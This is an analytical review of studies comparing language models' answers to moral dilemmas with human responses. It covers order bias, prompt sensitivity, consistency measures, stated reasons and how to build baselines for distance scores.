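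These models often favoured the rule decisively, whereas people broke it in 57% of their answers to the 20 dilemmas. On the full set, 19 of the 22 models kept the rule more often than not on the typical dilemma, and newer releases from most companies kept it more often than older ones. So the models' distance from people can't come only from exaggerating a human preference.

### Why noisy models can have a good cross-entropy

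Sauter and Schirmer compare models and people in three ways. Agreement sorts each dilemma into "break the rule" (more than 60% of answers), "keep the rule" (less than 40%) or "ambiguous" (anything between), and counts how often the model and the people fall into the same category. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the two shares, which with two options is the same as total variation. The third measure, cross-entropy, treats the model's share $m$ as a forecast of the human share $h$:

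$$\text{CE}=-h\ln m-(1-h)\ln(1-m).$$

The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If 60% of people would break the rule, a model that matches them exactly scores 0.67, and one that answers 50/50 scores 0.69, which is almost as good. A model that breaks the rule 98% of the time scores 1.58, although it sides with the majority. One that breaks the rule only 2% of the time scores 2.36. When people are this divided, a model that answers 50/50 therefore scores much better than a decisive model on either side.

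The table gives some of the results, from lowest cross-entropy to highest, with an imaginary answerer that always says 50/50 for comparison.

| Model | Agreement | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50/50 | – | – | 0.693 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.743 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.261 | 0.762 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.256 | 0.894 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 1.664 |
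| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1.789 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | 2.801 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | 3.435 |

GPT-4o Mini has the highest agreement of all 22 models but one of the worst cross-entropies, while Llama 2 7B has the best cross-entropy and is tied for the lowest agreement. Constant 50/50 answers would beat all 22 models on cross-entropy. This assumes natural logarithms, because with base 2 the lowest scores in the table would be almost impossible given how divided people were. The very high scores are harder to interpret because a model that gives the same answer all 60 times has infinite cross-entropy unless people unanimously gave that answer too. The researchers can keep the score finite by replacing the other answer's zero probability with a small number, but the score then depends on the number they choose.

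Sauter and Schirmer attribute the good cross-entropy of some small models to noise. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had boundary masses of 0.5 to 0.65, about the same as people's. But their agreement with people was only 0.30 to 0.35, about what they would get by picking one of the three categories at random, so they seem to have been undecided about different dilemmas than people were.

"Noise" could include order bias and missing answers as well as random choice. A model with a strong order bias would look undecided because the researchers averaged over both orders of the actions. They also recorded 50% for any wording of a dilemma to which a model gave no valid answer. Llama 2 7B refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, so some of its apparent indecision may come from missing answers.

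Claude 3 Haiku, an older and less decisive Claude model, had a low cross-entropy, a boundary mass of 0.5 and an agreement of 0.45. Sauter and Schirmer think the model reflects human hesitation, but an agreement of 0.45 means it matched on only nine of 20 dilemmas, and random guessing would match on six or seven.

### Changing with the context

A second test in the same study is harder to pass by answering at random. The researchers added details that tend to make people more willing to break a rule. One version of the hostage dilemma mentions the deaths and further crimes that killing the leader could prevent, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". For each detail, the researchers subtracted the share of rule-breaking answers to the original dilemma from the share when the detail was included. The average of these differences is the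 detail's AMCE.

If a model answered at random, its average shift would be zero whatever the detail. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, about as much as people did. But people responded most to family ties (12 points), then to emotional descriptions (10.5) and least to consequences (8), whereas most models responded most to consequences.

To see if models and people changed their answers on the same dilemmas, Sauter and Schirmer calculated rank correlations between the models' shifts and people's shifts across the 20 dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, had correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion, although its agreement with people on the original dilemmas was only 0.35. GPT-5.1 agreed more with people on the original dilemmas (0.45), but none of its three correlations was above 0.11. Llama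 2 7B's correlations were all slightly negative, which fits the idea that its good cross-entropy came from noise.

The researchers conclude that a model which matches people on a plain dilemma won't necessarily change its answers as they do. The evidence for any single model is weak, though. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation must be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only six of the 66 correlations are that high. The human shifts are also noisy. Each compares two groups of about 33 people, so chance would typically move the difference on a single dilemma by about 12 points, as much as the average effect of making the hostages family members.

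### The effect of training, and newer models

Instruction tuning seems to explain much of why some models answer evenly and others decisively. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. Instruction tuning brought predictions closer to people's answers on questions where most people agree, and moved them further away where people are divided. This matches the 95/5 and 55/45 examples. Hu and colleagues attribute it to tuned models following instructions better, which improves predictions, but also spreading their probability over fewer answers, which makes predictions worse when people disagree.

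The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base models' next-word probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, a method that works better for tuned models. They also asked the models to predict other people's answers, so the results show how well the models predict those answers, not what the models would choose.

Hu and colleagues' score runs from 100 for a perfect match to 0 for a prediction no better than uniform, and it can be negative. It is based on the model's total variation from people divided by that of the uniform distribution. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. They conclude that its predictions are still closer to uniform than to people, but that doesn't follow. If people split 80 to 20, predictions of 62 to 38 and 98 to 2 both miss by 18 percentage points and score 40, although the first is too even and the second is too decisive.

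Training isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 answers both too evenly and too decisively. On 19 of the 25 census questions, its answers were closer to uniform than to people's. On the Moral Machine, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that it mostly exaggerated people's preferences. Either the subject of the question or the way researchers collect the answers must matter too. GPT-4 can draw on a great deal of text about the value of human life, but it has no information about the sex of an unnamed person.

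In the most recent comparisons, models are nearly always decisive about moral questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave 78 moral dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered on a seven-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer with an average probability of 0.98. DeepSeek V3.2, the least certain of the eight, averaged about 0.69, which is still nearly five times the 0.14 expected from choosing uniformly at random.

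Being certain of an answer is different from taking an extreme position. Claude's most common answers were spread evenly along the scale, so it was often almost certain of a moderate rating. GPT-5.4's most common answer was at one end of the scale on 63% of the dilemmas.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models (2026)* reports similar behaviour on 2,939 everyday dilemmas. DeepSeek V3 was the most uncertain of the four models, but the normalised entropy of its repeated verdicts averaged only 0.157, on a scale where 1 means that every verdict is equally common. With two options, a split of about 98 to 2 would give that entropy. Base models scored close to 1 on the same measure on the census.

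Neither study compares the spread of its models' answers with that of people answering the same dilemmas, so the studies show that these models are decisive but not that they are more decisive than people. Researchers could test this directly with 56 of Wang and Koch's 78 dilemmas, which come from a dataset with an average of about 309 written human responses per dilemma. They would first have to convert those responses into ratings.

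Combining several decisive models is an obvious way to get more varied answers, but it may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge if one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had also judged. If the models' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that $k$ models provide is

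$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Across three datasets, the equivalent was 2.2 to 2.5 votes for models and 4.0 to 5.8 for people. The questions weren't moral ones, but the result fits the modest improvement Russo and colleagues got from their council of models.

### Which models gain and which lose

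On questions that divide people, small, older and untuned models can get a misleadingly small distance from the human average because they answer at random, follow the order of the options or fail to answer at all. The same behaviour gives them a large distance on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so a benchmark needs plenty of those questions to detect it.

Recent instruction-tuned models answer too decisively. They do well where people agree, but on a divided question they are far from the human average whichever side they take. When people split 55/45, a model that always chooses the majority's answer has a distance of 0.45 and one that always chooses the minority's has a distance of 0.55, so the score barely separates them. When people split 95/5, the distances are 0.05 and 0.95.

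Which models come closest to people therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. In the 14 kidney choices, the average majority was about 83%, so always siding with it would give an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.33 for tossing a coin. On six of the Moral Machine's nine attributes, however, tossing a coin would come closer to people than always taking the majority's side. The two strategies are equally distant when people split 75/25, which corresponds to an AMCE of 0.5. Only the human preferences for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones are clearly stronger than that, while age, at 0.49, is almost exactly at that level.

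A small distance from human averages on a moral benchmark is less likely to reflect indifference in current models than it was in the base models of a few years ago. A large distance has become harder to interpret, because a model's answers could either go against people's priorities or follow them more decisively than people do.

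## Whether the preferences survive rewording and rest on the same reasons

A distance well below the random baseline rules out random choice, but the model might still choose differently if someone reworded the dilemmas, or it might reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and in one of the tests they found a fault in the dilemmas that Takemoto wrote for language models.

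### Order bias in unbalanced dilemmas

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg first repeated the 2023 experiment on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 50,000 dilemmas from Takemoto's own program, and got almost identical AMCEs. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its preferences reversed.

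A model that always chooses the second option will have an AMCE of zero on every attribute only if each kind of character appears equally often under both labels, and in these dilemmas it didn't. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas about numbers. It also spared the pets, the old, people of higher status, the fit and the males in about three quarters of the dilemmas about those attributes. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for number and about −0.5 for humans over pets. Passengers always came under one label and pedestrians under the other, and the same was true of swerving and staying on course, so the AMCE for those two attributes would be 1 or −1.

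Order bias could therefore look like a set of strong moral preferences. Calculated from the rounded human effects, the distance from people would be 2.1 to 2.3 for a model that always gave the same label, about twice that of a model that answered at random. The smaller Gemma 2 models in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison were at 2.0. If that study generated its dilemmas in the same way, these models' distance may reflect a tendency to choose one label rather than unusual moral priorities. Order bias could also explain part of the fall in distance with model size, because small models tend to have the strongest order bias. Counting how often each model chose Case 1 would help show whether it does.

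PaLM 2, whose answers were furthest from people's in 2023, may also have tended to choose Case 2 regardless of what it described. Always choosing Case 2 would favour humans, females, smaller groups, people of lower status and the less fit, and Takemoto reports that PaLM 2 leaned towards all five. Oh and Demberg didn't test PaLM 2, so this is only a possibility.

Order bias can't explain all the results, though. Under the original wording, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. A bias that small would create AMCEs of only about 0.03 for the character attributes, so Oh and Demberg probably overstate the link between order bias and the model's original preferences. Their explanation fits the "(A)" and "(B)" results much better.

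They then changed the program so that each side of an attribute was equally likely to come first, and tested eight models on the new dilemmas. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of the dilemmas. With balanced dilemmas, both had AMCEs close to zero on many attributes. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, but on many attributes these differed substantially from those in the 2023 study. For fitness and swerving, the models showed no clear preference for either side.

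The result for fitness matters because fitness was the only one of the six attributes on which GPT-4 had seemed to disagree with people. GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 64% of its valid answers to the balanced dilemmas. On the old dilemmas, a bias of that size toward Case 2 would by itself produce a fitness effect of about −0.14, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto reported −0.1 for GPT-4.

### Small changes to the prompt

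Balancing the dilemmas removes false preferences but doesn't make a model's answers stable. Oh and Demberg tested stability by asking four open models about the same dilemmas in 16 ways, using eight versions of the prompt with two sets of labels each. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when some of these versions replaced the original prompt. The last row shows the percentage of dilemmas on which all 16 answers agreed.

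| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Labels swapped, outcomes in place | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Outcomes swapped, labels in place | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Double bars between sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Last instruction turned into a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
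| Same answer to all 16 prompts | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Random answers would change 50% of the time. The rate can be higher when a model favours one label or position and the new prompt makes it favour the other. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 78% of dilemmas when the outcomes swapped places, but in only 10% when the labels did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position fits the figures better.

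They conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. For the three smaller models, the figures at least show that something other than the moral content often decided the answer. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B are harder to interpret. The cosmetic changes altered 11% of its answers, but at a temperature of 0.6 some answers would also change if the researchers repeated the original prompt, and the comparison doesn't include such a repetition. All 16 prompts agreed on 12.6% of dilemmas, as the last row shows. If each new prompt had changed answers independently, at the average rate of 21%, they would have agreed on only about 3%. So the model's answers must be quite stable on some dilemmas and very unstable on others.

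To find the stable preferences, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each character attribute, in which only that attribute differed. They compared three prompts at a time and counted an answer as flipped unless all three agreed. Mistral 7B flipped in about 30% of the dilemmas about numbers and 36% of those about species. Llama 3.1 70B was also most consistent on these two attributes. Llama 3 8B flipped in 45% of the dilemmas about numbers and 67% of those about gender. Because its rates are close to 50%, Oh and Demberg say it can't reliably distinguish any of the attributes. But choosing at random between two options would produce a flip 75% of the time, so the model did better than chance on all six attributes, though only slightly on gender.

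A model whose preferences are stable on species and number but erratic on everything else would resemble the hypothetical respondent that follows only those two rules. That respondent's distance from the human average is about 0.9.

A model that misunderstood the instructions would also give erratic answers. To test for this, Oh and Demberg wrote dilemmas in which one option killed a group and the other spared it. They report high accuracy on these across the different prompts, so the models seem to have trouble with weighing one group against another, and not only with the format.

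### A measure of consistency across question forms

Oh and Demberg counted changed answers one at a time. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues had introduced a method that compares whole answer distributions. They wrote 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, and 687 clear ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. They put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three question styles with the actions in both orders. One style asked for "A" or "B", another asked the model to repeat its chosen action, and the third asked whether it preferred one action to the other.

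If $p_z$ is the model's answer distribution under form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $|Z|$ forms, the question-form consistency is

$$\text{QF-C}=1-\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} D_{\text{KL}}(p_z\parallel\bar p).$$

The sum generalizes Jensen-Shannon divergence to more than two distributions. Suppose a model chooses the first action 90% of the time under three of the forms and 10% of the time under the other three. The average is 50%, each form diverges from it by 0.53 bits, and the consistency is 0.47. A model that chose the first action 90% of the time under every form would score 1.

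A coin-tosser would score 1 as well, because its answers are 50/50 however one asks. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average entropy within each form (QF-E). The two measures are connected, since the entropy of the pooled answers is

$$H(\bar p)=\text{QF-E}+(1-\text{QF-C}).$$

The formula separates two kinds of evenly split answers. The coin-tossing model and the model that reverses itself both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit. For the coin-tossing model, all of it is uncertainty within each form. For the other, 0.47 bits are uncertainty within each form and 0.53 bits come from the change of form.

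On the clear scenarios, OpenAI's smallest models were fairly certain of their answers to each form of the question, but their answers changed between forms. The smallest models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, were consistent across forms but uncertain. GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM 2 were consistent and fairly certain even on the ambiguous scenarios. This is some evidence against the idea that PaLM 2 chose answers by their labels on the Moral Machine, but these scenarios were much shorter than the Moral Machine's, and Takemoto used the chat version of PaLM 2.

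Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that a method that assigned equal probability to every answer would be the most robust of all but would reveal nothing about a model's values. They suggest checking whether the answers predict anything else, as well as whether they stay consistent. For example, a model that rates family as very important should favour taking in an elderly parent over finding a care home. Across such cases, models' stated values correlated only weakly with their ratings of the actions.

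### Different formats and personas

Changing the number of options tests more than sensitivity to wording. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions. Each action follows one of six values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of morality. They asked about each action alone, then about every pair, every set of three and all six together, for a total of 42 questions per dilemma. They also shuffled the options.

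Most models favoured care and fairness in most formats, but other preferences depended on the format. GPT-4o seldom chose the action based on sanctity when it had alternatives, but agreed with it fairly often when asked about it alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority when it had alternatives, but rejected it when asked about it alone.

Only Llama's answers look inconsistent. GPT-4o's may be compatible, since an action can be acceptable even if another is better. Llama picks an action as the best of six and then rejects it, which is harder to reconcile unless it rates all six as bad. Jotautaitė and colleagues rate GPT-4o as the most consistent model they tested and Llama 3 70B as the least.

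Adding a single sentence to the prompt can change a model's distance from people. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as, for instance, a woman, a person with a PhD or a conservative, and compared their answers to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas with those of the matching group of human participants. GPT-4o's distance from people was 0.85 without a persona. It fell to 0.71 when the model played an older person and rose to 1.16, about the random baseline, when it played a progressive.

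GPT-4o's AMCEs with a conservative persona were a distance of 0.48 from those with a progressive persona. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive one people of lower status. Real conservatives and progressives hardly differed on the Moral Machine, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate political differences.

However, telling a model to be a progressive asks for different answers, so a persona isn't a neutral rewording, and a model that ignored it would be failing in another way. GPT-3.5's result is a bigger problem for distance scores. Its distance was 1.02 without a persona, and it fell under both personas in six of the seven opposing pairs, such as old and young, male and female, and rich and poor. If the model had moved closer by adopting one group's outlook, the opposite persona should usually have moved it away. More likely,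 adding any persona changed how it answered in general, perhaps by weakening its preferences. Kim and colleagues also followed Takemoto's method for generating dilemmas, so the imbalance may affect their figures.

### Whether choices fit a stable ranking

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), which adapts a test that economists use on shoppers. A shopper who buys apples when pears are cheaper, and pears when apples are cheaper, is hard to describe as having a settled preference. The paper tests whether models' moral choices contradict each other in a similar way.

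He gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to restrict people's autonomy for the good of society. The models first answered freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, they had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of five answers, all of which satisfied a constraint such as

$$2q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4+q_5=12.$$

The answers (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) satisfy this constraint because 2×3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12. Each extra point of agreement with the first statement requires giving up two points elsewhere, so the multipliers work like prices and 12 is the budget. Other rounds doubled the multiplier on a different statement or measured some answers downwards from 5, so that disagreement with those statements used up the budget.

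Suppose a model picks answer set $x$ in one round, although another set, $y$, would have cost only 9. It apparently prefers $x$ to $y$. In a later round it picks $y$, although $x$ would have cost only 10. No fixed ranking of the answer sets can explain both choices.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It shrinks the budget from 12 to $12e$, where $e$ is between 0 and 1, and ignores any rejected set that cost more than that. At $e=0.9$ the limit is 10.8, so both choices still count and the contradiction remains. At $e=0.8$ the limit is 9.6, the second comparison drops out, and the contradiction disappears. The dividing line is 10/12, so the index for this pair is 0.83. For all 160 rounds, the index is the highest value of $e$ below which no contradictions remain, including longer chains in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. A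 score of 1 means that some stable ranking fits every choice. (Seror's printed formula subtracts $e$ from 1, but his test treats higher scores as more consistent.)

A model's choices can contradict each other simply because its preferred set may not be among the 100 on offer. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated datasets made by choosing at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if at most 5% of the random datasets scored at least as high as it did. This comparison also deals with order bias. Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which was equivalent to choosing at random because the program had listed the options in random order.

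Seven models passed at the 5% level, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. About two of the 39 would pass by luck, so at least some of the models probably followed a ranking. Two more passed at the 10% level. The test couldn't distinguish the other 30 from random choice.

Even the models that passed were far from fully consistent. The lowest score among the seven was 0.333, which means that a budget of 12 has to shrink to 4 before the contradictions disappear. Seror warns that the limited lists push the scores down, so the scores probably understate how consistent the models are.

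It is also unclear whether the ranking was a moral one. Seror estimated each passing model's ideal answers and found them all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the set with numbers nearest 2.5 would have a stable ranking and could pass the test without considering the moral questions. Seror also tested only one wording, and he acknowledges that small changes to the prompt might alter the answers. His results show that some models' choices are consistent under one prompt, which is compatible with Oh and Demberg's finding that choices change between prompts.

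### The same verdict for different reasons

A stable match in choices doesn't establish a shared moral preference in the most demanding sense, because the model could be responding to different features of the case than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 items selected from an existing ethics benchmark. Seven models also judged each item, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

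These three commercial models agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89% of the verdicts, but their reasons were less similar to people's. In one item, someone asks whether the driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model called it morally wrong, which suggests that the models were judging the theft rather than the excuse itself.

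The models often agreed with people about excuses but gave different reasons. People's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38%), whereas the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. Different verdicts can't explain most of the difference in reasons, because the models agreed with the human majority on about nine in ten of these excuses.

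People and models that give the same verdict for different reasons can disagree on another case. When the excuse for not walking a dog was "I walked him yesterday", all three people rejected it as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, and one accepted it. A model that judges excuses mainly by whether they are morally wrong may accept one that is harmless but irrelevant.

However, people often disagree with each other about reasons. The table shows how well the reasons match between two people, between a person and a model, and between two of the commercial models. Where respondents could tick several moral principles, the score is the number that both ticked divided by the number that at least one ticked. Otherwise, it is the share of cases in which both gave the same reason.

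| Reason compared | Two people | Person and model | Two commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an action wrong | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles at stake in an excuse | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Agreement between a person and a model is 83 to 89% of the agreement between two people, so on any single item a model's reason is only a little less likely to match a given person's than another person's is. The difference is clearer in the totals, because the models lean the same way and agree with each other more than people do. Machidon and colleagues note that their five annotators share a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group of people might overlap even less.

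All these comparisons use the reasons that models give, which may not be the ones that produced their answers. PaLM 2 is a clear example, because it wrongly claimed that its choices led to fewer deaths. Takemoto asked for its reasons on dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians, the law played no part and the car didn't swerve. PaLM 2 often said it saved less fit people to reduce deaths, when the two groups were the same size. It frequently gave the same reason even after saving the smaller group, which meant more deaths. Takemoto didn't count how often this happened.

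PaLM 2's explanations cite saving more lives, a reason most people would accept, but its choices contradict that reason. Stated reasons that match people's are thus weak evidence of a shared reason unless the model's choices also change when the reason no longer applies.

### How consistent people are

People would also fail some of these tests. Shen and colleagues point out that the framing and order of survey questions affect people's answers. Bigman and Gray's studies suggest that the Moral Machine's human averages may not count as moral preferences if a moral preference has to survive every change of format.

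In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people who were asked the same question repeatedly departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. For a departure rate $d$, two answers from the same person differ with probability $2d(1-d)$, which gives a range of 11 to 32%. Llama 3.1 70B changed 11 to 14% of its answers after most of the small edits to the prompt, and 37% when the labels swapped places. By this rough standard, its answers were about as stable as people's except when the labels were swapped. Llama 3 8B changed 28 to 43% of its answers, mostly at or above the top of the human range.

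The comparison is somewhat biased in the models' favor, because the people answered the same question on different days and might have been tired or reconsidered, which doesn't apply to the models. Oh and Demberg also cite a comparison by Tjuatja and colleagues, in which models changed their survey answers in response to typos and similar alterations that people are known to ignore.

People's explanations may be no more reliable than PaLM 2's, and the published Moral Machine analysis doesn't compare visitors' explanations with their choices. Requiring true and matching reasons from a model therefore sets a standard that nobody has shown the human reference meets. This is a fair defence of comparing choices alone, but it supports only the minimal sense of "preference".

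It doesn't excuse order bias, because instability affects human and model averages differently. When one visitor changes an answer, the average over millions of decisions hardly moves. A model's average comes from a single respondent, and a change of prompt can shift all its answers in the same direction, as when new labels reversed nearly all of Llama 2's preferences.

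## Baselines, significance tests and other corrections to a distance score

Researchers can make distance scores easier to interpret by publishing other numbers beside them. The most useful are the distance of meaningless answers from the human average and the distance between two groups of people. A model that answers as people do should score well below the meaningless answers and close to the distance between the two groups.

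### Reference points

On the Moral Machine, random answers score a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human averages. Two groups of people from the same population will always answer slightly differently, so the distance between them is also above zero. Researchers can measure it by splitting the human respondents into random halves and calculating the distance between the halves, as if one were a model.

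In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of reference point, though not for moral judgment. People and models labelled sentences about migrants as solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed or neither. The first two each had four subtypes, making ten labels in all. Three open models each cast one vote per sentence, and the researchers calculated the total variation distance between those votes and the human annotators' labels.

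The result was 0.49, which sounds poor, since it means that almost half the votes would have to change to match people's. But two groups of annotators were 0.45 apart, and shuffling the models' labels among the sentences raised the distance to 0.75. The three models together had therefore come most of the way from shuffled labels to human agreement:

$$\frac{0.75-0.49}{0.75-0.45}=0.87.$$

Any single model did worse, at 0.57 to 0.59. With the subtypes ignored, the distance was 0.32 for the models, 0.19 between people and 0.59 for shuffled labels. The same calculation then gives only 0.68, so the models looked more human on the task where people agreed less with each other.

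The distance of 0.45 between people is probably too high to be a fair target. At most five people labelled each sentence, so each half contained very few people. If four annotators all had the same 70% chance of choosing one label over another, two random pairs would be 0.33 apart on average by chance. A fair comparison needs as many answers on each side as the comparison with the model has.

Shuffling would be a useful check on the Moral Machine too, because it keeps a model's order bias but removes any connection between its answers and the dilemmas. In the unbalanced dilemmas that Oh and Demberg found, a model that always chose Case 1 would have a distance of 2.1 to 2.3 both before and after shuffling. Readers who saw both distances would know that its apparent preferences had nothing to do with the characters.

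Two survey studies compared models with a second sample of people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared a Qwen model's answers about affordable housing with people's answers, within groups defined by political party and housing tenure. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) used one psychological scale that measures belief in a just world and another that measures gut feelings towards European Americans and African Americans. The table gives the average distances.

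| Study | Measure | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostikova and colleagues, ten labels | Total variation | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Kostikova and colleagues, four labels | Total variation | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* | Total variation | 0.098 | 0.561 |
| *The threat of analytic flexibility*, just world | Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| *The threat of analytic flexibility*, gut feelings | Wasserstein | 0.03 | 0.07 |

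In all 18 groups in the housing study, the model was further from people than people were from each other. The result for the just-world scale depends more on how the model is set up. The central 95% of model configurations had distances between 0.04 and 0.36, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 between two halves of the human sample. Some configurations were therefore as close to the human sample as its two halves were to each other. A researcher who tried many settings and published only the best result could make a model look human without improving it.

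The distance between two halves of the Moral Machine's respondents would be an almost impossible standard for a model to meet. With about 40 million decisions, the halves would have nearly identical AMCEs, and by a rough calculation their distance would be well below 0.01. A single visitor's distance from the human average would be a very lenient standard. Each session had only two dilemmas for each of the six character attributes, so a visitor's own effect on an attribute could only be −1, 0 or 1. On those six attributes, a typical visitor would be 1.5 to 2.2 from the human average, depending on how consistently individuals answer, which is further than most of the 52 models were on all nine attributes. A better reference would be the distance between countries, or between individuals who had answered many dilemmas, but neither bin Ahmad and Takemoto nor Takemoto's later scaling study reports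 any distance between people.

The human data can also be used to build a tougher baseline than random answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with people in a survey about 12 kinds of promotion, uses three such baselines. One ignores the differences between promotions but keeps the overall shape of the human distribution. The Moral Machine equivalent would be a model with the average human effect, about 0.3, on all nine attributes. It would favour the same side as people on every attribute, but it would give species and gender equal weight, while people give species more. Calculated from the rounded human values, its distance would be 0.60 to 0.66, about the same as that of the best of the 52 models.

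### A score with a meaningful zero

If $D$ is a model's distance from people and $D_0$ is the random baseline, the score

$$R=1-\frac{D^2}{D_0^2}$$

is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for random answers. It has the same form as the $R^2$ of a regression. A model that reversed every human effect would be at twice the random baseline and score −3. The table applies the score to the hypothetical answerers from earlier, and to the strong one after it starts tossing a coin in 53% of dilemmas.

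| Answerer | Distance | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0 |
| Weakly reversed | 0.86 | −0.19 |
| Strong | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Strong, with coin-tossing | 0.27 | 0.89 |

With this correction, the random answerer no longer looks human-like. But the correction cannot change the order, because the score always falls as the distance rises. The strong answerer still ranks last of the original three, although it shares people's priorities, and it would still score better if it chose its answers by tossing a coin.

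Rescaling makes results easier to compare across studies, because the ratio is the same whether $D$ is a Euclidean distance or an RMSE. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison, the median proprietary model would score about 0.3 to 0.4, the best model 0.70 to 0.75, and the smaller Gemma 2 models around −2. If the errors of the three models without preferences serve as the baseline in Vida and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had the smallest error, would score only 0.1 to 0.2.

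The SimBench score of Hu and colleagues works much the same way, and ten of their 45 models scored below zero. They found that they couldn't calculate it question by question, because it divides by the uniform distribution's distance from people's answers. That distance is zero when people split evenly, and a distance close to zero makes the score unstable. Suppose a model misses the human share by 0.10 on two questions. On the first, people split 55/45, so the uniform distribution misses by only 0.05 and the model scores −100. On the second, people split 95/5, so the uniform distribution misses by 0.45 and the model scores 78.

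Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average baseline for the whole dataset. In a dataset of just those two questions, the average is 0.25, and the model scores 60 on both. This makes the score stable, but a model's score on a question then depends on which other questions the dataset contains.

### Sampling error

A model can match people perfectly and still score above zero, because researchers see only a limited number of its answers. If 70% of people call an act acceptable and a model has exactly a 70% chance of doing so, ten answers will include exactly seven "acceptable" verdicts only 27% of the time. The average total variation from people is 0.11. For larger numbers of answers $n$ and a human share $p$, it is approximately

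$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}},$$

which gives 0.037 for 100 answers and 0.012 for 1,000.

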